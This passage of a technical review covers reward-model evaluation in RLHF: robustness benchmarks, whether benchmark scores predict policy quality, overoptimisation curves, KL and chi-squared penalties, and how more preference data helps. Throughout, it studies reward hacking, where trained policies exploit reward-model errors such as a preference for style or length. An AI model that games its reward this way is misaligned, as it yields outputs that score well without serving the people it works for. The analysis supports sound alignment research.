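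Swapping datasets changes many things at once, so another approach is to edit the test pairs in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such edits to RewardBench, a 2024 test set of 2,985 prompts on which leading reward models had reached 95% accuracy. It tested seven reward models that output scores and three generative ones. The table shows one of each, both developed by Skywork.

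| Edit | Scalar model, 8 billion parameters | Generative model, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one word from each text | 91% → 89% | 92% → 90% |
| Swap neighbouring letters in half the words | 91% → 84% | 92% → 88% |
| Paraphrase prompt and responses | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Swap the format of right and wrong maths answers | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
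| Add "bad" comments to right code and "good" to wrong code | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |

The paraphrases are more worrying than the nearly adversarial changes in the bottom two rows, because a different policy might well express the same content in other words. However, Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand, so some may have changed which response was better.

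The result for mathematics has a clearer explanation. Every correct maths answer in RewardBench put its result in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one put it under the heading "Answer". A reward model that favoured boxed answers could therefore score well without checking any mathematics. Among the seven reward models that output scores, 18 of the 28 edits also changed which one was most accurate.

Wu and colleagues reduced the drop in accuracy by training a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They added a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the squared difference between the two scores. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the average drop across all edits shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7, although most of the edits were very different from paraphrasing. The drop shrank partly because accuracy on the unedited questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, and partly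 because accuracy on the edited questions rose from 54.1% to 57.7%.

Because all the edited responses came from RewardBench, the experiment shows how easily a ranking can change but not how a newer policy's responses will differ. Style is one likely difference, since policies trained on human preferences tend to write longer and more heavily formatted answers. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of style directly. For most of its pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response, then produced each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Each pair therefore allows nine comparisons, one for each combination of styles.

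The best reward model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% accuracy. It ranked 89.0% of pairs correctly when the right response had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong response was more elaborate. In mathematics, that last figure was 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a DPO-trained chat model used through its implicit reward, showed the opposite pattern, with 69.4% accuracy when the wrong response was more elaborate and 57.5% when the right one was.

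These scores are from 2024, but later results show little sign of progress. The 14 sound reward models that *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested on RM-Bench scored between 65.9% and 71.2%.

RM-Bench also contradicts Lin and colleagues on implicit rewards. With the same training data, the implicit reward beat a scalar reward model by 2 to 5 points on all four datasets that Liu and colleagues tried. But it did worse than the scalar model when they didn't divide by the reference policy's probabilities, as the definition requires. The two studies used different base models and test pairs, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

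RM-Bench is also a limited guide to newer policies. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, and the researchers induced it to make the errors in the chat questions. Malik and colleagues found that reward models spot deliberately induced factual errors more easily than natural ones. A better policy's mistakes may therefore be harder to catch than those in RM-Bench.

There is less evidence on language. In the experiment by LeVine and colleagues, translating both the prompt and the summaries lowered accuracy by 7 points in Spanish, 8 in French and 9 in German, all languages with plenty of pretraining text. M-RewardBench (Gureja and colleagues, 2024) extends the RewardBench prompts to other languages. Like any test built on those prompts, it measures the effect of language separately from the response patterns of newer policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues,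 2024) covers real multilingual use, with 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena in over 121 languages. About 45% of the prompts are not in English. The best scalar reward model reached 66.6% accuracy, but this headline figure pools all languages.

### Does a high benchmark score make a reward model useful?

A reward model's accuracy can vary widely between tests. One that Malik and colleagues trained scored 88.9% on RewardBench, 70.1% on RM-Bench and 63.2% on the Chatbot Arena votes; guessing gives 50% on all three. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) notes that accuracy on a fixed set of preferences had become the standard measure, though it was still unclear whether it predicts how well a policy will perform.

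Around 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished ones from real users, so developers are unlikely to have trained reward models on them. On most of the prompts, a reward model has to give its highest score to the one right response among four. The top score at publication was 84.1%, and leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The four-response format explains some of this drop. A reward model with a 90% chance of ranking the right response above any given wrong one would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

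Malik and colleagues first checked whether RewardBench 2 scores track best-of-N performance. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The average result across seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. This correlation is strong, but it was measured on a weak policy. The researchers had tried stronger policies, but too many of the 16 responses were correct for differences between the reward models to show clearly.

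The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy against each of 17 reward models and averaged each trained policy's scores over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
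| Three built on Tulu models, deliberately poor | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu models, with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

RewardBench 2 identified the bad reward models, but differences between scores above about 50 did not predict policy performance. The nine matched models produced almost the same policy, although their scores spanned 19 points. The three models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, yet the highest scorer of all improved the policy by only 0.4 points. RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and the tests by Frick and colleagues also failed to predict policy performance.

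Best-of-16 moves the response distribution by only 1.8 nats, so the reward model only has to rank the policy's ordinary responses. Reinforcement learning can move the distribution much further. That may explain why success at one doesn't carry over to the other, but not why the reward model's lineage matters so much, especially since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training. One of the three Llama-based reward models was trained on the same pairs as most of the matched ones, including responses from the Tulu policy itself, yet the policy trained with it reached only 56.4. Missing coverage therefore can't be the whole explanation. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, but didn't show that this caused the failure. For technical reasons they tested only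 reward models that use the same tokenizer as the policy, so we don't know how a reward model from an entirely different family would do.

Frick and colleagues had people judge the final policies. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine popular reward models each chose a best response per prompt, to be paired with a lower-ranked one, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each set of pairs with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena then compared the policies without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes. On the site's rating scale the original policy scored 1178, with a margin of error of about 10. The best reward model raised this to 1216, but four of the nine left it between 1172 and 1176, no better than before. These four included three of the top five models on RM-Bench, among them the overall leader. (One of the other two produced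 a good policy, and Frick and colleagues did not test the other.)

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on individual human votes predicted the final ratings better than any other measure they tried. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with those ratings. A reward model's ability to put 20 chatbots in the right overall order barely predicted them, presumably because a reward model can identify the better chatbot on average without being able to tell which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Training a policy depends on comparing responses from the same language model, and reward models often get these comparisons wrong. Given one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, the best reward model chose correctly 69% of the time, and only 59% of the time on graduate-level science questions.

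A reward model's results in its weakest categories were more informative than its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) also supports looking beyond the average. Its benchmark tests six dimensions of preference separately, and scores on it correlate strongly with how well policies trained with the reward models perform. Many reward models do badly on several of the six dimensions.

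Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their tests and the final ratings. But with only nine reward models, that result is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.2 and 0.95, and they chose the best of many measures. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench and the results of reinforcement learning, but this estimate is even less certain because they used only four reward models.

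Another problem is that the responses in RewardBench 2 come from models from 2024 and earlier, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. For its safety questions, RewardBench 2 had to include deliberately permissive models because recent ones rarely gave a wrong response. As policies improve, their mistakes will look less like the ones in the test. The Chatbot Arena votes in the dataset by Frick and colleagues come from models of the same period, but that collection can be repeated with current models at any time.

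Even an up-to-date accuracy score doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) found, as Malik and colleagues report, that reinforcement learning also depends on how much the scores vary across one policy's responses to the same prompt. For example, with a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their scores. At the β of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues used, a score difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 55, while a difference of 0.01 multiplies them by only 1.2. Two reward models with these score differences would be equally accurate on the pair, but the second would barely change the policy.

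*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes the related criticism that accuracy counts every departure from the true reward as harmful, even though different errors affect training differently. For instance, overrating a response that the policy almost never generates may do little damage at first.

Multiplying all scores by a constant would fix score differences that are too small everywhere, but it wouldn't help a reward model that separates the benchmark's responses widely and gives nearly equal scores to everything a particular policy writes. A fixed set of other models' responses can't reveal this problem, but a developer can check for it without labels by sampling several responses per prompt from the policy and measuring how far apart their scores are.

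## What happens when a policy is trained against the reward model?

A reward model's scores don't affect which responses are in a fixed test set, but when a policy is trained against the reward model, high-scoring responses become more common. These include both good responses and responses that the reward model overrates.

### Why optimisation is a harder test

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If we sample 1,000 responses and keep the one with the highest score, that score will be about 4.6 on average, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error. The reward model badly overrates the selected response, even though its errors average zero across all responses.

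Gao and colleagues give the general formula for independent, normally distributed errors with both means at zero:

expected quality at score s = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

In regressional Goodhart, the reward model's score overstates quality, but optimising for it does no harm because a higher score still means higher expected quality. The effect is named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

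Quality falls only if the reward model's errors are worse among the responses that optimisation reaches. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart. Their example is a reward model that keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

One of the best-of-N questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a reward model with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold reward was 0.48. Among 100 responses, the highest-scoring was a sentence about tornadoes, with a score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, whose gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Results on single questions are erratic, and the gold model evidently makes mistakes too.

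Best-of-N can only pick from responses written by the starting policy. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection, each time on responses from the updated policy. If one response in 100 contains a flourish that the reward model overrates, early updates make it common, and later updates can favour more extreme versions that the starting policy would almost never have written.

### Early evidence

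Researchers saw this failure before they applied the method to chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using human choices between short video clips. The researchers normally kept collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start and never updated the reward predictor, the agents often did poorly on the true reward. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies.

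Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found the same problem with text in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They trained policies to different distances from the starting policy and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, people liked them less, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. For the policies furthest from the starting policy, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. This evidence is especially valuable because people judged the results, but the cost of human judgements limited how many distances the researchers could test.

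### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues optimised a policy against each small reward model and used the gold model described earlier to track the gold reward throughout optimisation. The main experiments used 90,000 training pairs, a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold reward. The curves that fitted best were

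best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly that benefit declines. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. They attribute the fact that α is lower than the slope of the reward model's own score to regressional Goodhart.

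Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). It returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd, and returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

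Suppose, with invented values, that α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N. With N = 8,192, log N is 9.01 and (N − 1)/N is almost 1, so the KL divergence is 8.01 nats and d is 2.83. The gain in gold reward is 2.83 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 2.83) = 0.66.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 | 0.80 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.76 |
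| 8,192 | 8.01 | 2.83 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The peak is at 4 nats, or about 147 samples. Drawing 8,192 samples takes more than 50 times as much compute and gives a worse result. But the reward model's own score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d in the real experiments, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000 and found that the formula still held. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. It was the best of several candidates, and it cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

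The gold reward peaked higher with reinforcement learning than with best-of-N, though at a much larger KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold rewards. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that overall performance rose and then fell during training, even in a pipeline that combined a Bradley–Terry reward model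 with other kinds of reward.

The smooth curves describe averages, and a single training run may be much less predictable. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories. The same model, prompted as a grader, supplied the reward, and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert, whose scores were treated as ground truth. The expert's scores rose and then fell within a few hundred steps, but runs that differed only in their random seed peaked at quite different points, so a developer cannot rely on one run's peak to decide when to stop the next. Ye and Benton also found overoptimisation difficult to reverse, which makes stopping too late hard to correct.

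### Reward model size and the number of comparisons

Larger reward models gave higher peaks in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. For best-of-N, both α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, and the benefit came from a lower β.

In the reinforcement learning formula, the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in β have a large effect. For example, if α were 0.8, reducing β from 0.30 to 0.25 would move the peak from 28 to 81 nats and raise the gain there from 1.6 to 2.3.

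More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size barely improved on chance. With 2,000, the average loss on held-out pairs was 0.686, compared with 0.693 (log 2) for a model that always predicts 50%. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times reduced the loss only to 0.684, whereas 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655, so the models needed more information and not just more training steps.

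Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster with extra data, but they did not need much less data to reach it. Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of their setup. The 2,000 figure also comes from GPT-3 models with at most 3 billion parameters, and reward models built on stronger language models may need fewer comparisons to beat chance.

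The researchers also suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through model size or through data. They found only weak support for this. They also did not find a clean law for how α and β depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* addresses that gap by linking the number of comparisons to the KL divergence a developer should allow.

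### What the KL penalty limits

The usual defence against overoptimisation is to subtract a KL penalty, equal to λ times the KL divergence, from the average score. The penalty limits how far the policy can move from responses like those in the training pairs, but it contains no information about which movements are good.

Under the ideal policy, a score difference of Δr multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(Δr/λ). Overrating a response by 0.5 therefore multiplies its odds by about 150 at λ = 0.1 and 22,000 at λ = 0.05. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the loss in true reward from an imperfect reward model and finds that the reward model's influence grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

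In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The gold reward depended on the KL divergence the policy had reached, and at a given divergence it was no higher with the penalty than without. The reward model's score was higher with the penalty, so the gap between predicted and actual reward widened. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

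Early stopping is still useful if it comes at the right time. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts, tuning λ improved the final gold reward. With the usual penalty on distance from the starting policy, the trained policy beat reference summaries 59.6% of the time. When they periodically reset the penalty's reference point to the latest policy, it won 67.5% of the time with the same reward model. They ran each version only once, but the result suggests that a penalty tied to the starting policy can limit improvement while the reward model is still useful. However, a moving reference point does not limit the policy's total distance from where it started.

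### When a KL penalty fails

A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small change in average score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous average score and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet are no better than it. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

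To see how, suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a response by more than t is 1/t³. One response in a billion is then overrated by more than 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 or more. Its KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats:

0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.15.

A more extreme policy can raise the average error by 10 with even less KL divergence. If it writes responses overrated by more than a million, only one response in 100,000 needs to be of this kind, and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. The other 99,999 responses are as good or bad as they were before training. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

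This argument shows only that bad policies with low KL divergence exist. Whether training finds them depends on how it proceeds, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Reinforcement learning reinforces only responses that the policy samples, and it will not sample one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Limiting the range of the scores also rules out the extreme case, because a bounded score cannot be heavy-tailed. However, a limit hides real differences at the top of the range. In their example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to care about very large gains or losses.

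They found little sign of heavy tails in their own tests of existing reward models. They scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the starting policy and gain less than 0.03 in average score. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so rarer and worse errors may exist.

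Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality indefinitely. But Gao and colleagues observed true quality rise and then fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true quality are not independent.

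In one of their counterexamples, true quality is normally distributed, and the reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses, those within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are also normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, because these errors vary more widely than quality does. Selecting more and more strictly for high scores therefore eventually gives responses of average quality. If the largest errors fell on bad responses, as with a reward model that favours padded answers, the result would be worse than average.

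Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation between the score and the true reward on the starting policy's responses. They define reward hacking as optimisation that breaks this correlation and leaves the policy with less true reward than it started with. Their remedy replaces KL divergence with χ² divergence, the measure in the bound by Tang and colleagues described earlier. If the correlation is r, and each gain is in standard deviations of the starting policy's rewards, then

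true gain ≥ [score gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

For example, if r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a score gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If the score rises by 0.6 or less, the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

χ² divergence averages the ratio of new to old probabilities, so it penalises large increases in very rare responses much more than KL divergence does. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that moves 0.15 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100,000. A χ² penalty would therefore block it, at least when the errors have a finite variance, as they do there. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that χ² penalties worked better than KL penalties in several practical settings, including RLHF. But their guarantee assumes a known correlation with the true reward, and a developer can only estimate this from labels.

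### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

Training depends on whether the reward model can rank what the current policy writes. Ye and Benton derive an approximation for one small update. The change in true reward is proportional to

average of (true reward × advantage),

where the advantage is a response's score minus the average score for its prompt, and the average is over the current policy's responses. If true reward and score are positively correlated within each prompt, a small step should help. If the correlation falls to zero, training moves the policy without improving it.

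Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this decline. They trained policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and general instructions, using a larger model as the gold standard. For a policy trained with a standard algorithm to summarise, the reward model's pairwise accuracy on the policy's own responses fell as KL divergence grew, approaching chance (50%) at high divergence. The gold reward peaked at about 100 nats and then collapsed, while the reward model's score continued to rise.

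The algorithm samples several responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If the reward model puts a response on the wrong side of the average, the update pushes its probability in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues found that the share of such errors grew as training continued.

The damage varied widely between tasks and models. The table shows how often the gold standard preferred a policy's response to the reference response, before and after ordinary reinforcement learning.

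| Task and policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% |

On general instructions, both policies ended up worse than they started, even though the researchers chose the training settings by gold win rate. The result for Pythia 1B also depends heavily on the setup. Ackermann and colleagues reached 62.9% with the same policy model, task and gold model, but a different algorithm, KL penalty and number of training pairs. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, a very weak KL penalty led to collapse even with their proposed remedy, which gives less weight to responses whose advantage could easily change sign.

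Falling accuracy does not prove that the reward model's errors are growing. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends* found that a policy's responses became steadily less diverse during training. Similar responses are harder to rank, so some of the fall towards 50% may come from smaller differences in quality. But harder pairs cannot explain why the gold reward collapsed, because uninformative scores would not push the policy in any particular direction. The reward model must have been favouring worse responses at least some of the time.

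Ye and Benton observed a similar decline with a scalar reward model trained on the expert's numerical scores rather than on pairs. Its correlation with the expert fell sharply after a few hundred steps, and overoptimisation began within 200 steps of every update to the reward model. Correlation was an imperfect warning sign because, with other graders, the expert's scores sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive, perhaps because the approximation above holds only for small, idealised updates.

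Not every reward fails this quickly. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge scored a small model's answers to questions with known solutions. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the model was not exploiting the judge. However, the run was short, and correctness on these questions is much better defined than human preference.

Developers choosing a reward model before training can at least test it on the prompts they will use to train the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* compared accuracy on those prompts with accuracy on RewardBench 2. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor of which reward model would improve a policy most, and it correlated negatively with the actual improvement.

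## How much does more preference data help?

The simplest response to a weak reward model is to collect more comparisons of the same kind. Gao and colleagues found that this raises the peak of the gold reward, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

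√min(log M, K).

If K is smaller than log M, the policy cannot move far enough to use everything the reward model has learned. If log M is smaller, moving further doesn't help, because the comparisons contain too little information about which responses are better. Extra data helps little because of the logarithm: increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by a factor of only 1.4.

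| Comparisons (M) | log M | √log M | Relative to 600 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.4 | 2.53 | 1.00 |
| 6,000 | 8.7 | 2.95 | 1.17 |
| 60,000 | 11.0 | 3.32 | 1.31 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 3.55 | 1.40 |
| 30,000,000 | 17.2 | 4.15 | 1.64 |

### Where the formula comes from

Aouad and colleagues reduce preference learning to a selection problem. They imagine a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. A developer collects M comparisons without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The starting policy picks a suitable response without any knowledge of the rewards. The trained policy picks after seeing the comparisons, and its KL divergence from the starting policy may be at most K on average. Its gain Δ over the starting policy then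 satisfies

Δ ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Shifting the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation s by Δ takes a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2s²), so a budget of K nats allows a gain of at most s√(2K). A gain of two standard deviations therefore takes at least two nats, and a gain of four takes at least eight. In the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, the gain also rises with the square root of the KL divergence.

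M limits the reward because it limits how many responses are compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM suit the prompt on average. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so picking one of them gives only an average reward. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward suitable response that was compared. The best of m independent normal rewards exceeds the mean by at most s√(2 log m) on average. This bound grows slowly with m because very high rewards are rare.

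Neither step depends on how the developer fits the reward model, so no training method could beat the bound within these assumptions. A developer can come close to the bound by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. The gain then depends on the logarithm of √M, which is half that of M, so it falls short of the upper bound by a factor of about √2. The formula still holds when labels are noisy, because ranking each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins works almost as well as knowing the full ranking once there are enough comparisons.

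Aouad and colleagues therefore advise raising the KL budget in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Each doubling of the data justifies about 0.7 more nats, which in best-of-N sampling means roughly doubling N. But nobody knows p for real prompts, so their advice gives the budget's growth rate but not its starting value. The benefit of more data also depends on p. If 1% of responses suit a given prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the upper bound by a factor of 1.8.

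The strongest assumption is that comparing two responses gives no information about any others. Real reward models learn features, such as correctness, that also apply to responses they have never seen. In the linear model of Zhu and colleagues, enough well-chosen comparisons would determine the reward of every response, and only K would limit the gain. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real reward models follow the √log M formula.

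### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues took their labels from the 70-billion-parameter gold model mentioned earlier. One policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, about a third of them on coding. Pairing these responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasing amounts of this data, starting with 600 comparisons from two prompts. They had the same policy write 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, found the N at which best-of-N gave the highest gold reward, and recorded the gain at that N.

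For the smallest reward model, the curve a + b√log M fitted the peak gains with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a curve in √M and 0.571 for one in M. Without label noise, the √log M curve had an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three model sizes. It fitted equally well when the researchers replaced best-of-N with the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which they approximated by reweighting the sampled responses.

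The log M curve fitted the smallest model about as well as √log M did, with an R² of 0.990, but √log M fitted the two larger models significantly better. Adding label noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels, lowered R² to about 0.95 or 0.96, and log M then fitted the smallest model slightly better than √log M.

The choice between the two curves matters mainly for predictions beyond the data. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add 59% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 if √log M is right, and 74% if log M is. On either curve, early comparisons help far more than later ones. With √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 gives 41% of the improvement seen by 300,000.

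These results probably overstate what a developer would achieve. Aouad and colleagues chose the best N using the gold reward, which a developer cannot do. They also did not train a policy, and the same fixed policy wrote all the training and test responses, so the experiment leaves out the response shift that reinforcement learning causes. The labels came from a model, and the formula has not yet been tested on human preferences.

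The good fit also doesn't confirm the explanation behind the formula. In the theory, a policy gains only by choosing responses that appeared in comparisons, whereas every test response in the experiment was new. The gold rewards weren't quite normally distributed either. On all four prompts the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt?

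In that experiment, the number of comparisons grew only because the number of prompts did. The same 300,000 comparisons spread over more prompts might have helped more. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) varied the number of questions and the number of solutions per question separately, using a set of 11,000 mathematics questions. They trained either on all the questions with 5 to 40 solutions each, or on between an eighth and all of the questions with 40 solutions each.

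Adding questions and adding solutions per question both produced better reward models, as measured by best-of-N, but for the same total number of solutions, adding questions helped more. Hou and colleagues describe the improvement from adding questions as nearly linear, which is more encouraging than √log M growth, though it covers only an eightfold range. The labels recorded whether each solution was correct, not which one people preferred.

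The returns were much weaker once Hou and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning. The policy's average score on five tests was 50.7 before reinforcement learning, 52.3 after training with a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. On AlignBench, which tests general chat quality, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the preference labels.

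Training the policy on more prompts helped little. With over 200,000 prompts, the reward model's score kept rising throughout training, but results in mathematics and coding soon levelled off. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, performance even fell when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies gained less from the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, with an average gain of 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters and 1.9% for one with 200 billion. They think inaccurate rewards may be the cause. If so, better reward data could still help, but they didn't train policies on reward models that differed only in the amount of data.

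### Fifteen million votes from a web forum

Few developers can pay for millions of human comparisons, but they can get them free from web forums. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each pair has two answers to the same question, and the answer with more net votes counts as preferred. They trained scalar reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and measured the Bradley–Terry loss on other datasets throughout training.

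| Type of test | Examples | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Inserted factual errors, off-topic answers | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Objective | Mathematics, coding, science questions | No improvement | Slight improvement on two tests, decline on harder ones | Improved |
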